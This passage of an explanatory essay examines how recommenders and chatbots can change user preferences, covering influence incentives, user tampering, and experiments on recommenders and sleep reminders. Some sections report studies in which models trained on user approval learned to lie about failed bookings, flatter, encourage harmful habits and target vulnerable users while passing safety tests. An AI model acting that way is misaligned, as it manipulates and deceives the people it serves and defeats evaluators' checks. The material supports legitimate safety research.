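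In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight describes two ways a platform can go wrong. It may understand how familiarity works but not plan far enough ahead to profit from introducing anything new. Or it may treat engagement as a sign of fixed quality and overlook its own effect on engagement. In the second case, the platform reaches what Knight calls a self-confirming equilibrium. It plays a good style until listeners tire of it, and correctly predicts that they will. But because it never gives them a rest from the style, it never learns that their interest would have recovered.

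*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Knight checked the mathematics with 1,000 simulated trials. In the trials, the mistaken platform eventually stopped trying new things. Moderate random error in its predictions improved listeners' long-run enjoyment, because the platform played more unfamiliar music and repeated familiar music less often, but a lot of error reduced their enjoyment.

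Knight's example is hip-hop, which started at Bronx parties in the 1970s and took about two decades to become the best-selling music in America. An algorithm that tested it on disco fans for a few weeks might have dropped it. But radio stations neglected hip-hop for years, and it still spread through parties and records. The argument works only if one platform controls nearly all of what people hear. The model has no human participants, and the benefit of random error depends on the assumption that enjoyment first rises and then falls with exposure. The model is a good reason to run longer tests than the two-week trial of Spotify's podcast suggestions, but it can't show whether real platforms have narrowed anyone's taste.

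A milder explanation for some of the same data is that the system helped people discover their preferences rather than changing them. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) starts from the idea that people often discover what they like only by trying it, while companies decide what they get to try. A listener who comes to like hip-hop after ten songs may have acquired a new taste or discovered that they would always have liked it. In both cases, their clicks in the first week were a poor guide to that taste.

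### Does frequent retraining solve the problem?

Many developers already expect data to drift, and they retrain often to deal with it. Their reasoning is that the next model will pick up any change in users, whatever caused it.

This is right about prediction, since retraining removes the running app's error completely. If the developers had estimated the weight once and displayed 0.4 forever, the runner's weight would have risen to 0.6 and stayed there, leaving the app wrong by 0.2. With retraining, the weight rises to 0.8, so the app's effect on the runner is twice as large. Retraining weekly instead of monthly would only get the runner to 0.8 sooner, if they responded to each new number in the same way. Chaney and colleagues' simulation is consistent with this, since lasting convergence appeared only with repeated training.

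Retraining may not even serve the developer well. Perdomo and colleagues showed that if the data respond weakly enough to the model, every stable model is close to an optimal one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that when the response is stronger, a stable model can be far from optimal. In a version of the paper's example, the error is $-\theta z + \theta^2/2$, and people respond so that $z = 0.75\,\theta$. Each round of retraining sets $\theta$ equal to the latest $z$, so $\theta$ shrinks by a quarter each time and approaches zero. But once people have responded, the error is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at zero, so retraining converges on the worst possible model.

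Miller and colleagues constructed that example to prove a point, and nothing suggests that ordinary recommenders produce such bad results. But it shows that a system isn't necessarily working well just because retraining has stopped changing it. They propose instead to estimate how people respond and account for that when choosing a model, which requires the same missing information as separating the baseline from the response.

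### Do paid raters stand outside the loop?

Chatbot developers have a different defence, which is that much of their preference data comes from people they pay to compare answers, who need not be users of the product. Pagan and colleagues' classification partly supports this, because under it retraining creates no loop through the data if the added data do not depend on the system's decisions.

Paid comparisons often fail that condition, because the answers that raters compare usually come from some version of the chatbot. If a model has stopped producing blunt answers, raters have no chance to choose them. Even if raters' standards haven't changed, the data will cover a narrower range of answers, and the fitted scores depend on which pairs appear. Raters' judgments can also depend on what they believe about the system, as the simulated driving experiment suggested. Raters are also members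 of the public, many of whom now use chatbots at home. If chatbots gradually change what people consider a good answer, they could change raters' standards too, but this is conjecture, and the size of any such effect is unknown.

Even perfectly isolated raters would solve only part of the problem. If the running app learned from outsiders who had never used it, shared the runner's original tastes and always gave an estimate of 0.4, it would display 0.4, and the runner's weight would rise to 0.6. The app would then be wrong about what the runner wants, because it had influenced the runner but not the data it learned from.

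If outside raters closely resemble the users and have not been exposed to the system, their choices give an estimate of the baseline that the users' own data can't provide. Outside raters also limit the process, since the weight stops at 0.6 instead of 0.8. For questions such as whether a piece of code runs or a translation is accurate, raters' tastes matter little, so the defence is much stronger.

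### When preferences are fixed enough

Treating preferences as fixed amounts to assuming that the response coefficient is zero. It never has to be exactly zero for the assumption to be useful. From the formula for the stable weight, the system overstates the baseline by

$$\frac{\text{response coefficient}}{1-\text{response coefficient}}$$

A coefficient of 0.05 gives an overstatement of about 5%, which is probably smaller than the other errors in most preference data. The overstatement grows faster as the coefficient rises, reaching 11% at 0.1, 100% at 0.5 and 900% at 0.9.

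The coefficient is likely to be small when people know their tastes from long experience, when they never see the estimate, and when the estimate has little influence on what they are offered. On MovieLens, recommendations hardly changed how much people expected to like a film. This suggests that some tastes are not easily changed by recommendations, though it doesn't estimate the coefficient.

Small effects stay small only if people drift back towards a baseline. The running app's formula assumes they do, because each month's weight starts again from 0.4. If the weight instead started from the previous month's value and rose by 2% a month, it would double in about three years. The experiment on X gives some reason to worry that effects build up in this way, since people kept following the accounts that its algorithm had introduced. A trial lasting a few weeks could find a tiny effect in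 either case and be unable to show whether it would build up.

The purpose of the estimate matters as much as the size of the effect. A company that only wants to predict next week's choices under the same design can use the current weight of 0.8 and ignore where the preferences came from. It needs the baseline if it wants to change the display, compare its product with having no product, or claim that it is giving people what they wanted all along. Developers of a map app can usually treat an experienced driver's preference about toll roads as fixed, but if a running app shows beginners a pace score every day, its developers should measure how the beginners respond before assuming the same.

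## Checking whether training rewards changing the user

The running app that displays its estimate can double a runner's interest in pace, but its training does not reward this, because each month it only fits the estimate to the runner's latest choices. Other developers train systems to score well over a series of interactions, so an early action can raise later scores by changing what the user wants. If it raises later scores by more than it lowers earlier ones, training will favour that action, even if nobody at the company meant to change users.

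### A model in which preferences can move

Reinforcement learning usually treats its task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the system observes a state and takes an action, the state changes, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, keep this structure but let the reward function change. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

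$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of states of the outside world, such as the routes open today.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. Each $\theta$ covers everything that affects how they judge an outcome, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences.
- $A$ is the set of actions the system can take.
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change the world, the person or both.
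- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to a step.

A person can score steps they are not living through. For example, someone who has never believed a conspiracy theory can still have a view about coming to believe one.

In the paper's main example, a feed can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. His scores depend on which outlook he has:

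| Who is judging | Feed does nothing | Feed shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the developers train the feed to maximise the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and showing conspiracies scores −100 + 100, or 0. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 and showing conspiracies scores 100. Over ten, the totals are 100 and 800. Training therefore rewards influencing Bob whenever the horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up the scores, is longer than two. The original Bob's objection counts only once, because the changed Bob gives every later score.

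The payoffs are invented, and adding them together assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale, which nothing guarantees. A sceptic might say that if the original Bob dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have scored the first step at −1,000. Carroll and colleagues reply that the changed Bob could then raise his own scores to match, and the original Bob could lower his again, without end.

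Training can even favour influence that neither version of a person wants. In another of the paper's examples, the person originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and after being influenced scores them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, inaction earns 15. Influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 45 (0 + 20 + 25), because the changed person scores both options higher. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) had already warned in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that a system which learns its goal while pursuing it may make choices that are worse by every relevant reward function.

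To say that the feed changed Bob, one has to say what he would have been like otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline, which is how a person's preferences would have developed had the system done nothing. If $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing, a policy $\pi$ influences the person when

$$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

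where $H$ is the horizon. A training objective has an influence incentive if every best policy influences the person in this sense. Changes that would have happened anyway don't count, but side effects do. If the best policy happens to change people, the objective has an influence incentive whether or not the change helped to earn the score.

The baseline is harder to define for a feed, which has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as equivalent to doing nothing, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

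### Whose scores the training adds up

Few developers decide explicitly which version of a user their system should serve, but their training method more or less decides it for them. A recommender that learns from clicks or watch time takes each score from the user as they are at that moment. If developers learn a reward model once and then train a system against it for a long time, the scores come from the user as they were at the start. When people rate a finished answer or conversation, they judge all of it from the outlook they have at the end. Bob's example shows how much this matters over three steps:

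| Training method | Whose scores count | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement at every step | Bob at that step | 30 | 100 |
| A reward model learned once | Bob at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Feedback on the finished output | Bob at the end | 30 | 300 |

Feedback on finished outputs gives a system the most opportunity to influence the person who judges them. Even with a single step, showing Bob conspiracies earns 100, because he gives the rating after they have changed him, while doing nothing earns 10. Chatbots are usually trained in a similar way, since a rater reads a whole answer before judging it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this training may reward flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information, if that gets the rater to approve.

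Serving the initial self looks safest in the table, but only because most readers share Bob's initial outlook. If the developers had learned the reward model after he became a conspiracy theorist, the best policy would keep him one and convert him again if he drifted back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically relearning the reward model might not help, since Bob would ask for conspiracies each time.

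An assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can also lead the person to abandon them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The assistant encourages him, but he comes to hate the poet's life and scores every further step at −10. By his original scores, the assistant should still keep encouraging him.

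The match between methods and selves is only approximate. It requires, among other things, that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from what it records, and that different people's preferences respond to its actions in the same way. When these conditions don't hold, a reward model blends the views of many people at many moments. Carroll and colleagues expect such a blend to reward some undesirable influence too, because nobody designed it to weigh those views sensibly. When paid raters provide the feedback, training also rewards influence over the rater, who may never use the product. Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidate objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use.

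### Putting preferences into the state

Someone used to ordinary MDPs may wonder why this needs a new model. The state could include Bob's preferences, just as it can include the weather, and one fixed reward function could take them into account.

Putting Bob's preferences into the state works mathematically. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen how to score a whole sequence of events, an ordinary MDP can represent that choice by storing the full history in the state and giving all the reward at the end. But the proof assumes the developer has already made that choice. If the developer scores each step by the preferences Bob has at the time, the feed will still turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Otherwise, the developer still has to decide whose scores count.

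The payoffs alone can't settle this choice, as another example from Carroll and colleagues shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she does want them, even for times when she will be tired again. The payoffs are exactly the same as in Bob's example. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the payoffs has to treat the two cases alike.

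### Long and short horizons

Bob's example might seem to depend on well-chosen numbers, but Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result. It covers cases with two possible sets of preferences, a finite number of states, actions with predictable results and no way back once the person has changed. Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average score per step that policy $\pi$ earns in the long run, starting from state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$, when each step is scored by the preferences of the moment. If some policy $\pi$ satisfies

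$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{changed}}) - \max_{\pi_0}\, \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_{\text{original}}) > \varepsilon$$

then there is an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. Here $s'$ is the state just after the change, $s_0$ is the starting state, $\pi_0$ ranges over all policies that never change the person, and $\varepsilon$ is some positive number. In words, if the changed person can be made to give higher scores on average than the unchanged person ever would, sufficiently far-sighted training favours changing them.

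This is because influencing someone lowers the system's reward once, then raises it at every later step. If changing someone loses 1,000 points and then adds one point per step, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 steps. Bob's case falls slightly outside the theorem, because doing nothing returns him to his original outlook, but the arithmetic is much the same. The theorem covers only the best policy, which a given training method may not find.

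Shortening the horizon removes some kinds of influence, but it also hides later harm. A system trained on one step at a time can't learn a plan that takes ten steps, or one whose benefits arrive only after the horizon ends. In the clickbait example, a misleading headline earns a higher score now but leaves the reader disillusioned, which lowers every score afterwards. A feed trained only on the next click will learn to show that headline. With a longer horizon, the best policy is to show ordinary news until the last step and then switch to clickbait, because the lower scores that follow fall outside the horizon.

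According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Longer horizons could also make other kinds of influence worthwhile, such as building a compulsive habit over several weeks. No horizon is safe for every kind of influence, so a developer has to consider which kinds are possible in a particular product.

The horizon can also be hard to identify. Suppose a recommender predicts how long a user will keep watching after each possible video, and always shows the video with the highest prediction. The length of a session depends on the recommendations that follow, and each round of retraining uses sessions that the previous version shaped, so the recommender can be optimising over more than the one step it appears to consider. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as long-horizon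 reinforcement learning. YouTube was optimising session watch time in this way in 2016, although real conditions are messier than those in the argument.

### Incentives that appear when the training changes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that a short-sighted learner can act as if it were far-sighted. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner does pick it up. An incentive to change users can be present in a feed trained on the next click but stay hidden, because training never links today's recommendation to next month's clicks.

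Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a learner either cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on the current round should defect, and ordinary algorithms almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to have better scores when they were compared, so they spread, even though each copy still learned only from its current round.

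Even without this selection, a standard algorithm called Q-learning failed the test in three of five runs and cooperated 80–90% of the time. It rarely switched actions, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, and its estimate of the value of cooperating included the benefit from that earlier round.

The researchers also simulated a news site in which showing readers a topic raised their interest in it. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also shifted faster and further. The simulation assumed that exposure raises interest, so the result is evidence about training rather than about real readers. Moving the copies between separate environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, largely fixed the problem in the game but not on the news site.

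A company could create the same kind of selection without any special algorithm. If it trains several feeds on the next click, runs each for a month and keeps the one with the best monthly figures, it rewards whatever raised those figures, including changes in users. So a check for influence incentives has to cover how staff choose between versions as well as the formula in the training code.

### User tampering

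The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, raised the concern about recommenders in 2019. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes his warning that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning might choose items for their long-term effect on users as well as for users' present interests. If the recommender is rewarded for clicks, it could get more reward by changing people so that they click more reliably.

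Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering and give a precise test for it. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. Developers can make this comparison in a simulator by training twice, once with the effect switched on and once with it off. The accuracy of the result depends on how well the simulator models people's responses.

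In their own simulation, a recommender chose 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan, so each one raised the user's chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%.

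With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way to change the centrist's preferences.

This tampering gained few extra clicks. A simple policy that recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source earned about as many, yet repeated training kept producing the polarising strategy. A company might avoid tampering without losing much engagement, but it can't assume that training will avoid tampering when the gains are small. The simulation is weak evidence about actual feeds, because it assumes a strong, predictable response to opposing views, and experiments with real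 users have found small effects or none.

Armstrong and colleagues describe two properties that would rule out this sort of steering. A learning process is unriggable if the system can't push it towards a reward function that is easier to optimise. It is uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment. They prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse also holds if the range of possible environments is wide enough. Tastes aren't facts that a recommender can learn in this way. An app can learn a runner's date of birth without altering it, but the runner's taste for canals may depend on what the app has suggested. For this reason, Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most existing remedies for systems that tamper with their own reward function don't carry over to systems that tamper with users.

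### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Ratings from a chatbot's own users are tempting training data because they cost nothing to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training on such ratings might do, using language models to play the users. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. In each round, the model held short conversations and was then trained to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

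The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour in four settings. Some wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, and some wanted agreement with their politics. Some wanted to book a trip but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Others were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging the habits, agreeing with extreme opinions, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and leaving out the risks of smoking.

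Only the last setting comes close to changing what someone wants. A lie about a booking changes what the user believes, and agreeing with a user's politics may not change anything. In the smoking example, the simulated user enjoyed the harmful choice and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The researchers call this setup unrealistic. The experiment shows that training on approval rewards whatever gets approval, and changing what people want is one of several ways to get it.

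When only 2% of the users in the therapy-like setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference from the original model. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are less exposed to this because a model usually has no information about the individual rater. A stored profile removes that protection, since it can reveal who is lonely or easily persuaded, and training can exploit that information without anyone intending it.

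Adding standard safety data did little to fix the problem, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead began talking users out of making them. The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but this was too unstable to produce more harm than shorter training, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction about long horizons.

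In one study, Claude's users gave high ratings to conversations in which they handed over moral judgments. This lends some support to the concern that training rewards changing the user, though the study did not train a model on the ratings.

Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user believes even when it is wrong, is the best-studied case. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes it worse. In the standard idealised form of this training, the new probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

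$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Let $A$ be 1 if a reply agrees with a false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For small $\beta$, the rate of agreement changes by approximately

$$\beta \, \mathrm{Cov}(A, r)$$

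where the covariance is over the original model's replies. Sycophancy therefore grows if agreeing replies score higher on average than other replies.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and that agreeing replies score 1 and corrections score 0. With $\beta = 1$, training raises the agreement rate to 54%, and with $\beta = 2$ to 76%. If the model had initially agreed only 1% of the time, $\beta = 1$ would raise the rate to 2.7%. A model that already gives the right answer almost every time is therefore fairly well protected. Under strong training, the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, so a few flattering replies with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

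Shapira and colleagues trace the higher scores to raters who favour agreement. In their computational experiments, such gaps in reward were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derive a penalty on agreement that stops this stage of training from increasing sycophancy.

Sycophancy can be called an influence incentive even though a chatbot that agrees with people leaves their views where they were, because the comparison is with how those views would have developed without the chatbot. Someone who would have asked a friend, heard a good objection and changed their mind may now keep the mistaken belief. How often this happens is an empirical question, which we can't answer from the mathematics of training.

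### What legibility adds

None of this predicts which preferences a system would push people towards. The theorem on long horizons requires only that some changed preferences earn higher scores. Legibility suggests that these would be preferences for things the system measures, because it can best satisfy people who want those things.

In the running example, a route's value was $w \times \text{pace} + 0.8 \times \text{scenery}$, and the app recorded only pace. Suppose the app can find routes one unit faster than average. Because it can't see scenery, those routes will have average scenery. Each suggestion is worth $w$ more to the runner than an average route, which is 0.4 for the original runner and 0.8 for one who has come to care twice as much about pace. This increase comes entirely from the change in the runner, since the app is no better at finding routes. By the original weight, the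 same suggestions are still worth only 0.4 more than an average route.

If the developers train the app on a year of monthly ratings, this gain is large enough to matter. Suppose a month of tiresome messages about pace raises the weight but lowers that month's rating by a full point. If each later rating is 0.4 points higher than it would have been, the total gain exceeds the loss by the third month of higher ratings. If the app could also record scenery, it could please the runner without changing their preferences, and training would reward changing them less.

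Krueger and colleagues note that a recommender can raise its average accuracy by making people's clicks easier to predict or by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. On their simulated news site, a single type of user typically dominated after a few hundred steps.

The incentive does not depend on people adopting a measured category. Training would reward the app as much for making the runner fond of canal paths as for making them care about a pace score. The incentive also doesn't show that either method would work on real runners. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether systems trained this way push people towards the features those systems record. A simulation would be an easy first test. Developers could train the same app twice on the same simulated runners, once with scenery in the data and once without, and check whether it pushes them towards pace only when the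 scenery data is missing.

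## Testing for preference change in a working system

Suppose people who have had the running app's pace score for three months choose fast, flat routes more often than similar people who have never seen it. The score may have changed what they want, but four other explanations could also account for these choices. They may be signalling to the app or to friends who can see the score. They may have learned something about the routes, such as that the canal path has good lighting. The app may be offering them more flat routes. Or it may have revised its estimate of their tastes, and therefore its suggestions, while their tastes stayed the same.

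Developers can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time and watching the gap between the two groups:

| Explanation | With the score switched off | When choices stop affecting future suggestions | After weeks without the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed preference | Gap remains, at least at first | Gap remains | Gap remains or fades gradually |
| Strategic signalling | Gap closes if the signal was for friends | Gap closes if the signal was for the app | Gap closes at once |
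| Learning about routes | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains until people forget |
| Changed menu | Gap remains while suggestions differ | Gap remains while suggestions differ | Gap closes, unless people kept routes they found through the app |
| Updated estimate | Gap remains, because the estimate still picks the suggestions | Gap stops growing, because the estimate stops changing | Gap closes |

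It makes sense to test first whether the menu explains the gap, by asking everyone to choose from the same fixed list of routes. If the gap disappears, the app was offering the groups different routes. To tell whether a revised estimate was the reason, the developers need records of what the app estimated and offered each day.

Learning is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because it predicts nearly the same behaviour as a changed preference. People's choices among unfamiliar routes help distinguish the two. Someone who has learned that the canal path is well lit has no reason to favour fast routes in a strange city, but someone who has come to care about pace does.

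People also learn about their own tastes by trying things. *How do you know you won't like it* models this learning. In the model, if the options always share the same features, more experience adds little information, and people's judgments can shift or contradict each other even though their underlying tastes are fixed. For example, a runner whose fast routes all follow water can't tell whether they enjoy the speed or the water. The test routes should therefore vary pace and scenery independently.

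### Signalling to a music player

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether people act differently when they think an algorithm is learning from them. They recruited 750 people and analysed the results of 657. Everyone had two five-minute listening sessions. The player picked songs at random, so nothing they did affected which song came next.

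Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes. They told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new. On average, people in the likes group liked or disliked 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the listening-time group, about 1.8 times as many (the paper's abstract gives 1.9). Random assignment should have made the groups' tastes in music about the same. A platform that treated these clicks as a plain record of taste would have wrongly inferred that the likes group had much stronger opinions.

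The researchers also varied whether people had a reason to signal. Half the participants heard at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the others heard that the study was about what the general public likes. To see why this matters, let $U(Z,B)$ be what a listener gets from responding to song $Z$ with behaviour $B$. A naive listener and a strategic one then solve different problems:

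$$\text{naive: } \max_{B}\, U(Z_t,B) \qquad\qquad \text{strategic: } \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t,B_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the listener's rule for responding to songs and $T$ is the number of songs the listener plans for. The strategic listener accepts a worse response now if it brings better songs later. When $T$ is 1, there are no later songs to improve, so the two listeners behave identically. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds.

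The researchers found no significant sign that information about what the algorithm attends to mattered more to people who expected recommendations, as it should have if they were clicking to get better ones. They suggest that people may bring habits from services like Spotify into the laboratory, which would blur the difference. Participants may also have used the like button more because their instructions had just mentioned it. But that can't explain why people told about listening time gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than people told nothing new, since the listening-time instructions never mentioned those buttons. Some of the behaviour was very probably signalling, though perhaps less than the ratio of 1.8 suggests.

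More signalling doesn't necessarily mean worse data. The researchers counted likes and dislikes together, so their main result can't show whether the clicks were honest. Someone who starts pressing "like" on every song they enjoy helps the algorithm, but one participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described strategising on real platforms. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, its totals varied a lot between runs, and the survey question gave examples of the behaviour.

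In practice, developers risk being misled when they compare clicks across versions of a product. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm might get more likes because people dislike its suggestions and are trying to steer it elsewhere.

### The celebrities who told people to go to bed

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users, stopping for each user once one clip had appeared. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

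Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, so the effect on people who received one because of the campaign must have been much larger. The researchers estimated that these people's late-night use increased by 93% that week.

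They argue that the recommender's estimates of how much some users liked celebrity content were too low. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little evidence that could correct those estimates. The sleep reminders accidentally supplied that evidence, and the recommender revised its estimates and served more appealing feeds. On this account, people's tastes stayed the same while the system's estimates of them became more accurate.

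The mix of videos in the feeds offers some support. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign took up a larger share afterwards, and did so for the full eight weeks. But the share of celebrity videos themselves rose by only 1.5% in the campaign week, compared with 3.9% for games, which is odd if the recommender had detected an interest in celebrities. The extra late-night use may also explain part of the shift, since the recommender takes the time of day into account.

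Luo and colleagues then split viewing into two parts:

$$\text{videos watched} = \text{videos recommended} \times \text{share watched}$$

A typical user of the platform gets about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them, or 30%, for at least five seconds. The share watched rose within almost every category, but it should have stayed roughly the same if the recommender had only shifted its recommendations between categories. The researchers think the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category. They "cannot fully exclude" that the celebrities made people feel more attached to the platform, although viewing of live streams, which this recommender doesn't control, did not increase.

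These data don't rule out a change in tastes. Someone who had developed a new interest in celebrities would have clicked on more celebrity videos, and the recommender would have followed with related ones, so the feeds would have shifted similarly. Someone who had got used to staying up late might also have kept doing it. The researchers note that feeds changed most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, about whom the recommender had the most to learn, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The researchers didn't measure users' preferences or well-being, so the results can't show whether people who watched videos at 4 a.m. were glad to be doing so.

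After the campaign, the platform could have distinguished between the explanations by showing both groups the same videos. If the treated users still watched more, something about them had changed. The platform could also have deleted the campaign week's data from the recommender for some treated users. If their late-night use then returned to normal, the revised estimates had probably caused the increase.

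Deleting the data matters because a standard method for finding lasting changes in users doesn't work by itself on a personalised platform. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured changes in people's willingness to click on search ads. Google gave two groups different treatments for months, then gave both the same one. Any difference that remained had to come from the groups' earlier treatments. To follow the change as it happened, Google also compared people who had been on the new treatment for a long time with people who had been on it for only a day. Willingness to click approached its new level along a roughly exponential curve, as the runner's weight on pace does in the running app. A study usually took about three months.

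In Google's case, the researchers could attribute the remaining difference to the users. With a personalised recommender, the difference could also come from what the system learned during the earlier period. In the weeks after the sleep campaign, for example, both groups were getting the standard policy again, but the recommender had learned different things about them.

### Randomising the number on the screen

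The running app displays a weight of 0.8 for a runner whose weight is 0.8, which fits many combinations of baseline and response. To find out which is right, its developers can randomise the displayed number. They show half of a group of such runners 0.8 and the other half 0.2, keep the suggested routes the same for everyone, and after a month estimate each runner's weight from choices between fixed pairs of routes. If the average weights are 0.8 and 0.5, then

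$$\text{response} = \frac{0.8-0.5}{0.8-0.2} = 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{baseline} = 0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

The calculation assumes a linear response, like the one Adomavicius and colleagues found for television ratings. But a straight line fits any two points, so the developers should add a group who see 0.5. If the response is linear, that group's weight will be 0.65. They also need a group who see no number, because the baseline of 0.4 comes from extending the line to a displayed weight of zero. A displayed zero tells runners that they don't care about pace at all, which may affect them differently from seeing no number.

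So far, the test can't distinguish caring about pace from signalling. For half the runners in each group, the developers should make the test choices private, keep them from affecting future suggestions, and tell the runners so. The choices still need a real stake, which the app can provide by loading a route the runner picked for that day's run. Suppose the response is 0.5 when choices can affect future suggestions and 0.3 when they are private and can't. Signalling then accounts for 0.2 of the 0.5. That would be an underestimate if some runners didn't believe the promise, or signalled out of habit, as Cen and colleagues suspect their participants did.

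Next, the developers switch the number off for everyone for eight weeks and repeat the test on the same pairs of routes. If the weights in the two main groups are now 0.6 and 0.45, the gap has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.15, so half of the effect remains. In the simple version of the running-app loop, the gap should have vanished within a month. If a gap remains after eight weeks, preferences carry over from one month to the next, and small effects could accumulate.

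All of these measurements still use pace, the app's own category. The developers should also record things the app doesn't score, such as how much people enjoyed a run, how far they would travel to reach a wood and whether they ever run without the phone. In the Apple Watch trial, *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, people who saw step counts 40% too low walked about as much as before. Compared with people who saw accurate counts, however, they ate less healthily and their self-esteem fell, which step data alone would not have shown.

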